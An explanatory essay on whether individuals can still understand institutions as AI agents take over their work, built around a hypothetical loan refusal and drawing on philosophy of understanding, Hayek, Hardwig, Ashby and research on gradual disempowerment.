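# Can individuals still understand their society as AI becomes part of it?

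## What does it mean to understand a society, and to be outside it?

Most adults know roughly how markets, banks, courts and tax offices work, enough to apply for a loan, contest a bill or guess what a new law will do to their rent. For most of history, people did the work inside these institutions, and anyone who wanted to know what they were doing could at least ask. AI systems now do a growing part of that work, and some of them deal directly with other AI systems. Philosophers, sociologists and AI safety researchers have therefore begun to ask whether an individual can still understand a society that runs partly on machines, and what she would have to give up to do so.

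One of two rival answers, the outsider argument, is that people who are not closely tied into AI systems will probably lose their grasp of how society works, and that this is dangerous because people who cannot follow what is happening to them cannot defend their interests. The argument is related to the thesis of gradual disempowerment, which is that people lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces them in its work, without any sudden takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, develop that thesis mainly as a claim about influence, but they also warn that an AI-driven economy might grow too complex for people to follow, and compare its human members to cattle, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence". *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) explicitly links understanding to control, arguing that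 a society that can act on the world without understanding it cannot recognise its own mistakes and gradually cedes control to the systems it relies on.

According to the integration argument, understanding can still grow, but only if people join their thinking to AI systems and to one another, which will reduce their autonomy. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) comes near this view. It treats human and machine behaviour as interdependent and, under the name of hybrid intelligence, looks for ways the two can jointly create better forms of organisation. This is a weaker claim than that people must integrate to understand anything.

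According to both arguments, a person who stays outside a society loses some understanding of it. The arguments differ on whether a person gains any by going inside, and the answer depends a good deal on what "understanding" means.

### A refused loan

In a hypothetical case, a woman who runs a hardware shop asks her bank for a loan to refit it. The bank's AI agent, a program that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses each step itself, handles the application. It gets her turnover and payment record from a credit bureau's agent and projects that the shop will clear 21,000 a year before insurance. It then requests a quote from her insurer's agent, which has just raised its estimate of flood risk in her street. The quote is 4,100 a year, up from last year's premium of 2,400, which leaves a surplus of 16,900. Repayments would be 14,000 a year, and the bank lends only if the surplus is at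 least 1.25 times the repayments, or 17,500 in this case, so its agent rejects the application.

All this takes a few seconds. The bureau's agent adds the refusal to her file, where the insurer's agent will find it when it next prices her policy. The bank sends her a letter giving only one reason, insufficient projected cash flow.

### Information, prediction and control

To understand something is to grasp how it works well enough to explain it and to say what would change if a part of it were different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) notes that institutions can be understood in this sense, as can fields of study and other people. It distinguishes understanding from knowledge because understanding concerns connections. A person can know that it is raining while knowing next to nothing about why. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she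 has never seen and predict which other parts will behave differently if she alters one of them.

The shopkeeper knows the reason given in the letter. If the bank also sent her the complete record of messages between the agents, she would have a correct explanation of the refusal but might understand it no better than before. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, starts from the idea that having a correct explanation is not enough, since one must also grasp it. He takes grasping to be roughly an ability to recognise the things the explanation mentions when one meets them.

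The philosopher Alison Hills (2015), in *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement*, spells the grasp out as a set of six abilities. Let *p* be the thing to understand and *q* the reason for it. Someone who understands why *p* can, in the right circumstances and to at least some extent:

1. follow another person's explanation of why *p*;
2. explain it in her own words;
3. conclude from *q* that *p*, or that *p* is likely;
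4. draw the corresponding conclusion in a similar case, from *q′* to *p′*;
5. given *p*, supply the right explanation, *q*;
6. given *p′*, supply the right explanation there too.

Hills drew up the list for moral questions, such as why giving to charity is good, but it also applies to the loan. Here *p* is the refusal and *q* is that the new premium pushed the surplus below the bank's minimum. If the shopkeeper's nephew works at the bank and tells her "it was the insurance", she may now know why the bank refused her. If she also understands why, she should be able to judge the chances of the florist next door, whose premium has also gone up but who plans to apply for a much smaller loan. On Hills's account, a person can know why something is so without understanding why, because understanding requires abilities like this one.

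The philosopher James Woodward (2000) makes a similar point about explanation in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*. For him, an explanation must answer what-if-things-had-been-different questions. The ideal gas law explains why the pressure rose in a sealed, rigid container because it gives the pressure that any other temperature or volume would have produced, as well as showing that the rise was to be expected. The loan refusal can be explained in the same way. With the other figures unchanged, any premium up to 3,500 would have left a surplus of at least 17,500, and she would have got the loan. With the premium at 4,100, she could still have borrowed a smaller sum, with yearly repayments of 13,520 or less. A person who can work this out sees the refusal as one of a range of possible outcomes and knows which changes would have led to a different one.

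Woodward's account also separates understanding from prediction. In his example, falling air pressure causes both a storm and a low barometer reading. The reading predicts the storm well but doesn't explain it. If someone repeatedly set the dial by hand, choosing high or low at random, storms would come and go regardless. Woodward calls such a change an intervention, meaning a change to one thing that can affect a second thing only through the first, and that is independent of the second thing's other causes. The shopkeeper could have a signal that works like the barometer. Suppose a notice reading "policy under review" appears in a customer's account whenever the insurer's agent revises a flood estimate, and the shopkeepers in her street have learned that a refused loan follows. They could forecast refusals well, but persuading the insurer to delete the notice would not get anyone a loan.

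Understanding is also different from control. Woodward writes that explanatory relations are ones that could be used for control "in principle", a qualification he adds because the manipulation may be out of anyone's reach. The shopkeeper might work out exactly which premium would have saved her application and still be unable to lower it. Conversely, many people can drive a car without knowing how its engine works.

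Explanations in the social sciences rarely rest on laws without exceptions, and Woodward argues that they need not. A generalisation can explain if it stays true under some range of interventions, however limited, but it may not hold outside that range. The shopkeeper's figure of 3,500, for example, holds as long as the bank keeps its rule of 1.25 and its agent makes projections as it does now. If the bank replaces the agent next month, her understanding will be accurate only for the old arrangement.

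The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports objections from Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa to the idea that abilities make understanding special. They point out that ordinary knowledge also takes abilities. Even to know that a traffic light is red, a person must be able to notice when it changes. This dispute is about whether understanding is a separate kind of mental state, and the question about society doesn't depend on the answer. Either way, a person who can answer what-if questions about her bank is better placed than one who cannot.

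A more important dispute is whether people can gain understanding from testimony. Much of what people believe about society involves epistemic dependence, which means taking others' word for what one cannot check oneself. Knowledge is easy to pass on this way. If a stranger who knows that the train leaves at 4:15 tells someone, that person now knows it too. Myles Burnyeat held that understanding cannot be passed on in the same way, and Hills agrees, because skills in general are hard to pass on by telling. Stephen Grimm and Kenneth Boyd reply that it sometimes can. If a colleague arrives late and says "traffic", the listener understands at once because he already has the concepts that the explanation needs. Both sides can accept that a listener who lacks the background gets little from being told, so a true explanation from an AI assistant would help the shopkeeper to the extent that she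 already knew something about lending. Her own sense of having understood would be weak evidence of whether she had. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often wrongly believe they understand how a helicopter gets its lift or how pedals drive a bicycle.

### One head or several

The understanding discussed so far is individual understanding, which a person holds in her own head and can use without consulting the system it is about. A loan officer who can explain a refusal only by pressing a button marked "explain" does not have it. Three people connected with the loan have it to different degrees.

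| | Could explain | Could say what would have changed the result | Could not explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shopkeeper | How her shop earns its money; that banks lend where they expect repayment | Very little, beyond "a better year" | What pulled the projection down, or that her insurer had any part in it |
| The loan officer | The rule of 1.25, and that the shop missed it by 600 | That a smaller loan would have passed | Why the insurance cost in the projection had risen |
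| The bank's auditor | The whole sequence of messages, and that the premium decided the outcome | That a premium of 3,500 or less would have reversed it, which she can confirm by rerunning the bank's agent | Why the insurer's agent raised its flood estimate; how the bank's own model computes its projections |

The auditor is ahead partly because of her access and partly because of legibility, the degree to which people can read and follow a system's records, messages and reasons. If the agents had exchanged long strings of numbers instead of sentences, her row would be shorter.

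If these three met with an underwriter from the insurer, together they could explain nearly everything that happened. This is an example of collective comprehension, which is what a group of people and machines can explain and predict together, whether or not any member can do so alone. It does not require a group mind. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) gives a working test for the human case. The members must have understanding that fits together, and they must be able to find and combine the right expertise, examine their disagreements, and maintain these abilities as the evidence and the membership change. By this standard, the message log on the bank's server is a resource that becomes part of what the group understands only when someone can find it, read it and connect it with what the others know.

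*Why and How to Do Science* sets a stricter standard, which it calls durable collective human understanding. This is a grasp of how and why the world works, spread across a community of human inquirers who can explain, predict and contest claims and who teach newcomers to do the same. Machines do not count as having this understanding, so the two standards can lead to different conclusions about the same facts. If the bank replaces its auditors with an AI system that answers questions about lending more accurately than they did, collective comprehension in the wide sense may rise while the human share of it shrinks.

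Much of the disagreement between the outsider argument and the integration argument reflects the difference between what a society understands collectively and what its individual members understand. A society could explain and predict more about itself than any earlier society, even as each of its shopkeepers understood less of it than their grandparents did. Evidence that people and machines do well together therefore does not refute the outsider argument, and evidence that individuals understand less does not refute a claim about what they can do together.

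### The model and the bank

Nobody fully understands the neural networks used in AI, which can make it seem that nobody can understand an institution that relies on them. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024), a review of literature up to January 2023, gives four reasons why these networks are hard to understand. They contain an enormous number of values, what they learn is spread across those values, an automatic process trains them, and it is difficult to work backwards from a finished network to the procedure it follows.

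But understanding the bank is different from understanding the model. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* draws on a 2022 argument by Sullivan that people can use a model to understand a phenomenon without knowing every detail of the model's computation. The auditor, for example, cannot inspect the network to see how it projects a surplus, but she can say what the bank does with the projection and which inputs would change it. An engineer who had never heard of the rule of 1.25 might trace every step of the computation and still have no idea why anybody was refused a loan.

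The separation has limits. Leech and colleagues note reports that systems for assessing people for credit, jobs and release from prison seem to reproduce existing racial biases. It is fair to ask whether the bank's agent would have projected a different surplus for a shopkeeper of another race, which is a what-if question about the bank. An auditor can partly answer it from outside the network by feeding in paired applications, though she learns less about the cases she did not think to try.

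A person also needs to know whose behaviour they are trying to understand, the agents' or the firms'. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) argues that a collection of agents which rigidly execute pre-programmed strategies is better described as a society of the firms that operate them. If the three agents in the loan case are like that, they simply apply their firms' policies at speed, and a person who understands the bank, the bureau and the insurer understands the case. If the agents reason for themselves, they may develop strategies and form coalitions that no firm intended, and then knowing the firms' policies will not be enough.

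### Inside and outside

The bank, the bureau, the insurer and their agents form a coupled system, meaning a group of people, AI systems or both whose actions continuously depend on each other's outputs. The premium affects the bank's decision, the decision goes into the bureau's file, and the file affects the next premium. An outsider is a person who is affected by a coupled system but takes no part in its workings.

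Hardly anyone fits that description fully. The shopkeeper filled in a form, so the system runs partly on information she provided. The florist may send her own AI agent to bargain with the bank's, which would involve her more, though she might understand the bargaining no better than her neighbour would. The loan officer works inside the bank and learns things that no manual contains; *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that people continuously acquire norms and unstated assumptions through everyday interaction. But the officer and the auditor are both outsiders to the insurer. People can therefore be outsiders to different degrees, and to some systems more than others. They also have only partial choice about this. Kulveit and colleagues expect that avoiding AI will become steadily harder, and that some parts of culture may become closed to anyone without an AI intermediary, much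 as people now need lawyers to deal with the legal system. A client with a lawyer is partly an insider, because she takes part in the case, but through someone whose work she cannot fully check.

Integration is the degree to which a person thinks and acts through a coupled system. The lowest degree is occasional use of a tool, and the highest would be a direct connection to the brain. An employee who consults an AI system before every decision is well along this scale, even without a brain implant.

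The price in the integration argument is autonomy, a person's ability to form her own judgements, act on them and withdraw from arrangements she rejects. These parts can fail separately. Hills describes autonomous judgements as "self-given or self-made", which covers the forming of a judgement and leaves out the rest. The shopkeeper's judgement of her bank is entirely her own, and if every other lender buys its data from the same bureau, she has no way to withdraw. (*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* uses the same word for a program's capacity to reason and act independently, which is a separate matter.)

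Sovereignty means final authority over one's own affairs, and people claim it for a person, for a state or for humanity as a whole. *Why and How to Do Science* makes this kind of claim when it speaks of collective self-determination and holds that a society governs its world only if it can decide together what to pursue. The person who has authority may not be the one who understands. If the bank lets its loan officer overrule the agent, she can grant the loan without knowing why the premium rose, while the auditor who can show exactly what went wrong has no power to lend.

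## How much of a society could one person ever understand?

The bank's auditor understands the refused loan better than anyone else connected with it, but even she cannot say why the insurer raised its flood estimate. AI does not explain all of that gap, since an auditor in 1950 who found an insurance company's letter in a paper file would have known about as little of the insurer's reasoning. How much understanding people could lose depends on how much they had, and social theorists have long argued that it was not very much. As early as 1767, the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson wrote that human institutions grow more complicated than anyone could have planned, and that nobody can fully understand them even once they exist.

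### Streetcars, money and tin

The sociologist Max Weber (1919), in *Science as a Vocation*, asked an audience at Munich University whether they knew more about the conditions of their own lives than a hunter-gatherer or a herder did. He thought they hardly did. A streetcar passenger who is not a physicist has no idea what makes the car move, and doesn't need to, because he can count on it to run. The hunter knows far more about his own tools. Weber's other example was an institution, money. He bet that almost every economist in the hall would give a different explanation of why it buys more at some times than at others.

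Weber offered no evidence about what hunters know, and he may have made them sound wiser than they were. In *The Creative Powers of a Free Civilization* (1960), a chapter of *The Constitution of Liberty*, the economist Friedrich Hayek observed that people follow many habits without knowing why they work. He thought this was probably as true of early societies as of modern ones. Weber's comparison holds up better as a claim about proportions. A hunter uses far fewer tools than a passenger does, and can explain a much larger share of them.

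Hayek likewise says that as knowledge in general grows, any one mind can absorb a smaller share of it. A woman who knows as much as her grandmother did, in a society whose total knowledge has doubled, knows a smaller share of the total but has lost no knowledge. Anyone arguing that AI will reduce people's understanding therefore has to show that people will be able to explain less than before, or less of what they need to.

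A society can function despite ignorance on this scale, and Hayek explained why in an earlier article, *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that no one mind ever holds all the facts needed to run an economy. They are scattered among many people, in pieces that are incomplete and often contradict each other. Suppose a tin mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for tin. Tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Manufacturers use less of it or switch to substitutes, which raises the price of the substitutes, so people who use those economise too. Tens of thousands of people end up saving tin, though hardly any of them know why it became scarce. Hayek compared people following prices to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials.

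A manufacturer who follows the price of tin responds correctly to a shortage without understanding its cause. That is enough as long as the price is sound and she only has to adjust to it. The shopkeeper can see from her premium of 4,100, which is also a price, that insuring a shop in her street has become expensive, and she may decide to put in flood barriers. But if the insurer used an outdated flood map, she can't find the mistake from the premium alone.

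### Experts who cannot check one another

Like prices, experts let people use knowledge they don't have themselves. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that most of what an educated person believes rests on trusting experts. A layperson often has good reason to think that an expert has good reasons for a claim, even though she has no evidence for the claim herself, could not gather any and might not understand the evidence if she saw it. Hardwig, who had struggled unsuccessfully with first-year calculus, believed in relativity this way. He considered such beliefs rational because a person who insisted on checking everything herself would lack the time and ability to do it, and would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

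Experts are in the same position with one another. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. Others spent about 50 person-years on the equipment, and then roughly 50 physicists spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five groups in different places looked through about 2.5 million photographs and measured 300,000 events to find the 47 they wanted. Hardwig adds that many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was produced. All 99 were experimentalists, so none of them could have made the changes in theory that the results might require. In Hardwig's view, either each author knows the result "vicariously", without having the evidence for it, or only the community knows it. In both cases, no single physicist understands the whole experiment.

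Hardwig thought a layperson can usually find out who the experts are, if necessary by asking other experts. The philosopher Elijah Millgram is less confident. His book *The Great Endarkenment* (2015) describes a society of specialists so narrow that they cannot properly assess the work they take from each other. Heather Douglas answered in *Resisting the Great Endarkenment* (2018) that experts should have to explain themselves, at least where outsiders cannot readily see whether the experts have succeeded.

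Millgram (2018), in *Are you Serious?*, replied that explanations do not let outsiders judge quality. When he presents a philosophical argument to a bright class, the students keep producing objections until he stops them. Some objections are fatal and others are beside the point, but it takes long experience in philosophy to tell which. The students can therefore follow the argument and still not know whether to rely on it. He also does not think outsiders can simply look at results, because most products draw on many fields, and when a product fails, the customer rarely knows which field was at fault. He suggests looking for patterns instead. If several fields that rely on the same supplier of knowledge all run into trouble, someone should inspect the supplier.

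Millgram takes most of his examples from philosophy and painting, where no test outside the field shows whether the work is good. Lending is easier to judge, because a bank learns within a few years how many of its borrowers have defaulted. Estimates of rare floods are harder to judge, because a street may stay dry for decades whether or not the estimate was right. An explanation can still be useful to someone who can't evaluate it fully. If the insurer tells the shopkeeper that her street lies below river level, she may well know that the street is on a hill, even though she can't assess the insurer's model of the river.

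### How well people judge their own understanding

People notice little of this dependence, partly because they overrate their own understanding, as Keil found with helicopters and bicycles. He and his fellow psychologist Leonid Rozenblit named this the illusion of explanatory depth and published the standard experiments in 2002. In the first, 16 Yale graduate students rated how well they understood 48 things, including zips, flush toilets and helicopters, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote the fullest step-by-step explanation they could of four of them and rated their understanding again. Finally, they answered a question that only someone who really understood the thing could answer, such as how a helicopter changes from hovering to flying forward, and gave another rating. The ratings fell after the written explanations and again after the question. The pattern was the same in a second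 study, with 33 undergraduates.

Mills and Keil (2004) note in *Knowing the Limits of One's Understanding* that adults judge themselves much more accurately on facts, stories and procedures than on explanations of how things work, so general overconfidence would not explain the gap. A person who thinks she can name the capital of Peru or bake a cake is usually right. She is more likely to be wrong when she thinks she can explain how something works, which is the ability that matters for understanding an institution.

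Philip Fernbach and colleagues applied the experiment to politics in 2013. They asked 198 Americans to rate how well they understood six policies, including a flat tax, a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions and merit pay for teachers, and how strongly they supported or opposed each one. After trying to explain, step by step, how a policy would work, participants rated their understanding lower, and their opinions became less extreme. In a second experiment, people who only listed reasons for their opinion did not become more moderate.

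Only half of this result has held up well. In 2021 Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio reported three preregistered replications, with 306, 405 and 343 participants. People again reported less understanding after trying to explain a policy, but their opinions stayed as extreme as before. Discovering that they don't understand a policy apparently doesn't moderate people's views on it, at least in a short online study.

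It is also not entirely clear what the falling ratings measure. *Broad Effects of Shallow Understanding* (Meyers and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments in which trying to explain one thing made people less sure that they understood something unrelated. After struggling to explain how a zip works, for example, participants claimed to know less about how snow forms. Explaining the zip cannot have exposed a particular gap in anyone's knowledge of snow, so part of the drop must come from a general loss of confidence. This makes surveys of how well people understand their society harder to interpret. If people felt they understood their bank less well after it brought in AI agents, this might mean that they had understood it before, or only that they had never had a reason to doubt their understanding.

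### What a single controller can handle

The psychiatrist and cybernetician W. Ross Ashby proved a limit that holds for any controller, however clever. His law of requisite variety, set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), applies where something disturbs a system, a regulator chooses a response, and the disturbance and response together determine the outcome. Variety is the number of different possibilities, conveniently counted in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number, so 8 possibilities make 3 bits and 64 make 6.

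Imagine an official who supervises a town's market. There are 64 equally likely kinds of trouble and she can give eight different orders. Each kind of trouble needs its own answer, in the sense that any one order has a different result for every kind of trouble. She would like the result always to be the same: normal trading. But with 64 kinds of trouble and eight orders, she must use at least one of the orders for eight or more kinds. That order will have at least eight different results, so she cannot get the number of outcomes below eight, whatever rule she follows. In bits,

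variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses = 6 − 3 = 3.

She would need all 64 orders to get the same result every time. But if she could tell only eight kinds of trouble apart, more orders would not help her, because she would give the same order in all the cases that looked alike to her. Ashby's law therefore limits a regulator's control by what she can tell apart as well as by the actions available to her.

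The law is easy to overinterpret. Real troubles often share a remedy, and if closing the market for an hour fixed half of the 64, the official would need far fewer orders. She may also accept any of several outcomes, which would reduce the number further. And the law concerns control rather than understanding. A historian who studied one of the market's crises for ten years might understand it completely without having any orders to give.

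In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published a second theorem in a paper called *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. The theorem is much narrower than the title, which became a slogan and, taken literally, would mean that nobody can control a society without understanding it. Their regulator detects the state of a system and responds, and it counts as good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. They proved that the simplest good regulator always gives the same response to the same state. If a regulator sometimes gave one response to a state and sometimes another, with different outcomes, it could make the outcomes more predictable by always giving the response that leads to the more common outcome. If both responses had the same outcome, using two of them would be needlessly complicated.

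In this theorem, a "model" is just a rule that assigns a response to each state. A written list of responses would qualify, as would a regulator that did the same thing in every state, if no other rule worked better. The regulator has direct access to the state, so it never has to infer anything hidden. It counts as "good" if it makes the outcome predictable, even if that outcome is terrible.

In 2021, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth worked out conditions under which something closer to the slogan holds. His regulator receives evidence about a system, stores a summary of it, and only then is given one of many possible goals. If the goals are varied enough, the summary must contain everything that the evidence reveals about the system. This is more like understanding as Hills and Woodward describe it, because someone who must be ready for many different what-if questions needs more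 than a list of answers to one of them. But much control doesn't require this. A central bank could hold inflation steady for years with a rule of thumb and still be unable to say what would happen under a different currency.

### Complexity at different scales

The physicist Yaneer Bar-Yam developed Ashby's idea into a claim about whole societies. His complexity profile measures how much information it takes to describe a system's behaviour at each scale, where scale means the number of parts acting together.

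| | Bits at scale 1 | Bits at scale 2 | Bits at each scale from 3 to 8 | Sum over all scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person decides alone | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Four pairs, with the members of each pair choosing alike | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| All eight choose alike | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

If all eight people decide independently, an observer needs 8 bits to record what they do, but nothing happens on a larger scale. If they act as one, a single bit describes them, and they can do things that need eight people. The sum over all scales is the same in each row, so a group whose members have a fixed range of choices can gain large-scale behaviour only by giving up some small-scale variety. Complex organisations lie between these extremes, with different people working together in groups of many sizes.

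Bar-Yam argues that collective behaviour can become more complex than any single person could direct. In a strict hierarchy, two workers in different departments can coordinate only through a superior they share. If the person at the top can choose between eight plans, the organisation can carry out at most eight patterns of coordinated action, however many people it employs. Workers who also make arrangements directly with each other can produce many more, but then no one person directs them. Bar-Yam thinks this is why large organisations have moved away from pure hierarchy as their surroundings became more demanding. He also thinks human civilisation now behaves in more complex ways than an individual does.

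The argument about hierarchies is sound if one accepts its assumption that all coordination passes through a superior. The historical claim is more of a sketch, since nobody has measured the complexity profile of a government or a civilisation. Like Ashby's law, the argument also concerns what a person can direct as events unfold. Someone who wants to understand an organisation can study its parts one at a time and doesn't have to describe it at every scale. In the table, describing what the eight people do in pairs takes half as much information as describing what they do separately. An observer who cares only about the larger scale can leave out the individual detail.

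### When a rough picture is enough

A coarse model leaves out most of the detail but still predicts what matters for a given purpose. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon explained in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) why such models so often work. Many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions are strong within each part but weak between parts. Each part therefore behaves almost independently in the short run, and the other parts affect it in the long run only in aggregate.

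Simon's example is a building whose outside walls let no heat through. Thick walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose a temperature difference between two cubicles in the same room halves every minute, while a difference between two rooms shrinks by 1 per cent a minute. After ten minutes, an 8-degree difference between the cubicles has fallen below a hundredth of a degree, while the same initial difference between the rooms is still more than 7 degrees. Anyone predicting how warm the building will be in an hour can therefore ignore the cubicles and use one temperature for each room.

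Animals use coarse models too. *Frontiers in Collective Intelligence* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) summarises a talk by the complexity scientist Jessica Flack on how monkeys keep track of who would win a fight. Each monkey has seen only some of the group's past fights, and it visibly signals submission to the monkeys it believes are stronger. Together, these signals sum up the history of fights better than any one monkey's memory could, and they let the monkeys avoid many dangerous new ones.

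People seem to carry similar outlines of much of their world. *Folkscience* (Keil, 2003) argues that people know far less detail than they think, but have skeletal frameworks of expectations, which they fill in when they need to, and some ability to judge whom to rely on for the rest. The shopkeeper has such a framework for banks, and it doesn't depend on knowing the rule of 1.25. She expects banks to lend when they think the borrower can repay, and so to be readier to lend her 50,000 than 100,000. She can also see why a year of high costs would count against her.

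But coarse models have limits. Hayek wrote that simplified models of how a social order develops can show little beyond the kind of forces at work. The shopkeeper's model explains why banks refuse loans, but not why her bank refused this one. Coarse models also depend on Simon's condition. When the bank's staff dealt with one another all day and with the insurer once a year, a person could treat the insurer as a single number, the year's premium. In the loan case, the insurer's new estimate affected the bank's decision within seconds. If firms exchange messages as quickly and as often as their own departments do, each firm becomes harder to study separately. How far societies are nearly decomposable is an empirical question. A similar question came up after Flack's talk, and Millhouse and colleagues remark that it is far from clear whether groups of animals divide neatly into modules, as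 digital computers do.

### The same limits for members

These limits also apply to people inside the system. Eight officials could deal with the market's 64 kinds of trouble if each specialised in eight of them. Someone would have to send each case to the right official, and choosing between eight people takes 3 bits. The official would then choose between her own eight orders, which takes another 3, making up the 6 bits needed. The group could then handle every kind of trouble, but each official could still handle only eight, as a single official could before, and might have little idea how her seven colleagues handle theirs.

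The physicists in Hardwig's example were as closely involved in their experiment as anyone could be. Scientists may also share the illusion of explanatory depth. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that philosophers should take this possibility seriously, though it relies on Keil's experiments with laypeople and not on a comparable test of scientists. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2010), Keil also doubts that scientists are so different from everyone else. He thinks science succeeds because scientists have learned to draw on understanding that they don't have themselves. Hayek thought that the difference between the knowledge the wisest person can deliberately use and the knowledge the most ignorant person can is insignificant compared with all the knowledge in use in a civilisation.

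Hayek exaggerates if the question is about particular institutions. The auditor can explain the whole exchange of messages and the shopkeeper can't, which makes a great difference to both of them. Members can consult records and colleagues, and they know whom to ask. But membership doesn't enable anyone to understand the whole system, whether or not the group itself can be said to understand it. The outsider argument therefore can't rest on outsiders' failure to understand the whole, since members don't understand it either. For the same reason, the integration argument has to offer more than membership.

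### What people did have

If no individual ever understood a whole society, the question is whether people are losing the more limited and specific understanding they did have. They understood some of their own surroundings, knew roughly how the main institutions worked, and had a fair chance of finding out why a particular decision went against them.

The first of these is local competence. Hayek stressed the knowledge people have of their own time and place, which gives nearly everyone some advantage over everyone else. His examples include a shipper who makes his living by filling the empty holds of cargo steamers, and an estate agent who knows which properties are available this week. Much of this knowledge never enters statistics, because statistics lump together things whose differences matter locally. The shopkeeper knows that her street stayed dry in the last great storm and that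 builders pay their bills late in January. Such knowledge is useful to her and to others only as long as some decisions depend on it. Hayek added that it can be used only if those decisions are left to the person who has it, or made with her cooperation.

The second is a stock of coarse models of institutions, like the shopkeeper's idea of what a bank looks for in a borrower. People built these up from dealings with clerks, from friends and relatives who worked in offices, and from the news. The experiments on explanatory depth suggest that people had too much faith in them. Walter Lippmann and John Dewey were already disputing in the 1920s whether such models were good enough for citizens to govern themselves. They were often good enough for private purposes. Someone who knew that insurers charge more for risky buildings could guess that a fire door would lower her premium, without having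 seen a table of fire losses.

The third is the ability to trace and contest a decision. Weber thought modern people are distinctive because they know, or at least believe, that they could find out how anything around them works if they wished to. Hardwig's trouble with calculus shows that this is too strong as a claim about each individual. It is more plausible as a claim about where an inquiry would lead. Forty years ago, a shopkeeper who lost a loan could ask the bank manager why, and might learn that her insurance had gone up. The insurer could refer her to an underwriter, who could show her the flood map. Each person she asked could give a reason for their own part in the decision, and might change their mind when she told them about the hill. Hardwig points out that even where she could not judge an expert's reasons, she could consult other experts, raise an objection that the expert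 might have to concede, or ask whether the expert had an interest in the answer.

Many managers refused to explain their credit decisions, and some had reasons they would not have wanted to state, such as the applicant's race. Federal law in the United States has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit only since the 1970s. How much a person could find out also depended on her money, education and patience, so the baseline varies by person and decade.

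A person can also have one of the three without the others. A newly arrived immigrant has almost no local competence, but with a good lawyer she may get a tax assessment overturned. Her neighbour, who has lived in the building for thirty years, knows which official to ring about the heating but has never managed to find out how the city sets his rent.

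## Why would people who stay outside AI systems lose their understanding?

According to the outsider argument, people like the shopkeeper will lose the ability to trace a decision that went against them, and much of what else they understand about institutions will go with it. Several writers have supplied parts of the argument. Put together, it runs like this:

1. AI systems do more and more of society's work by dealing with other AI systems.
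2. People who take no part in those dealings cannot follow them.
3. People learn how institutions work largely by taking part in them.
4. Competition penalises anyone who keeps slow steps that humans can read.
5. Therefore outsiders understand less and less of how their society works.

The premise about competition is a response to the obvious objection that banks and ministries could simply keep people involved. The premise about learning explains why outsiders would lose the understanding they start with.

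In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) expect companies' agents to deal more and more with the agents of their customers, partners and suppliers. When one company runs all the agents in a system, it can inspect and correct any of them. When several companies share a platform, they can agree on rules, but none of them controls the others' agents. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents. The bank, the bureau and the insurer are like companies on a shared platform. If the florist sent an agent that the bank had never dealt with, the case would be closer to the open internet. Either way, interactions between agents can cause failures that no single company can prevent.

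This loss of understanding is partly a forecast. Reid and colleagues report that organisations already use agents to process documents, answer customers and write software, but that agents from different organisations are only beginning to deal with each other. They add that agents work best where a computer can check the result at once, as in programming, and struggle where a qualified person has to judge it, as in law. Automated lending will therefore probably arrive well before automated courts, and people would stop understanding some institutions much earlier than others.

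### Four ways to lose track of a bank

An outsider may be unable to follow an AI system because she can't see its records, because there is too much to read, or because the records use concepts she doesn't have. She may also lose understanding she already had through lack of practice. A remedy for one of these problems may not fix the others.

In the loan case as it stands, the shopkeeper lacks access to the agents' few messages. The bank kept them to itself, so she never learned there was a flood estimate to dispute. Companies kept files from their customers long before AI, but somebody at the company usually knew what was in the file and might tell a customer. The shopkeeper's nephew at the bank may now have nothing to tell her, because nobody there has read the messages.

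Now suppose that the bank shows her everything, but the agents continuously review her credit and insurance and exchange 2,000 messages a day about her shop. At 20 seconds a message, reading one day's messages would take her about 11 hours. People inside a system have this problem too. In *The Enlightenment is Dead, Long Live the Entanglement*, the computer scientist Danny Hillis (2016) contrasts the 55 men who wrote the American constitution in one room with Wikipedia, which is too large and changes too fast for any contributor to read in full. Yet people learn a lot from Wikipedia by reading the article they need. The shopkeeper could likewise search the log for the day of the refusal, so the volume of messages is less of an obstacle to understanding one decision than to understanding the whole system.

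Speed is a different problem from volume. Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, write that it is unclear how human oversight would work when decisions are "too fast-moving or incomprehensible". If the agents settle her application in four seconds, she can't step in before they finish, but she can study the record afterwards for as long as she likes. Speed damages understanding mainly when the bank replaces its agent before she can work out how it treats insurance costs.

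Even a short, open record can be hard to understand if it relies on concepts people don't have. Suppose the bank's agent stops projecting a surplus and instead describes each applicant by 300 numbers, which it learned to compute from millions of past loans. It lends to applicants whose numbers fall in certain combinations. None of the numbers stands for cash flow, but the letter still gives "insufficient projected cash flow" as the reason because nobody could find a closer phrase. Stephen Wolfram (2023), in *How to Think Computationally about AI, the Universe and Everything*, describes a space between familiar concepts that consists mostly of "things we humans don't have words for". He thinks people can explore more of it by expanding their concepts, so the lack of words need not be permanent.

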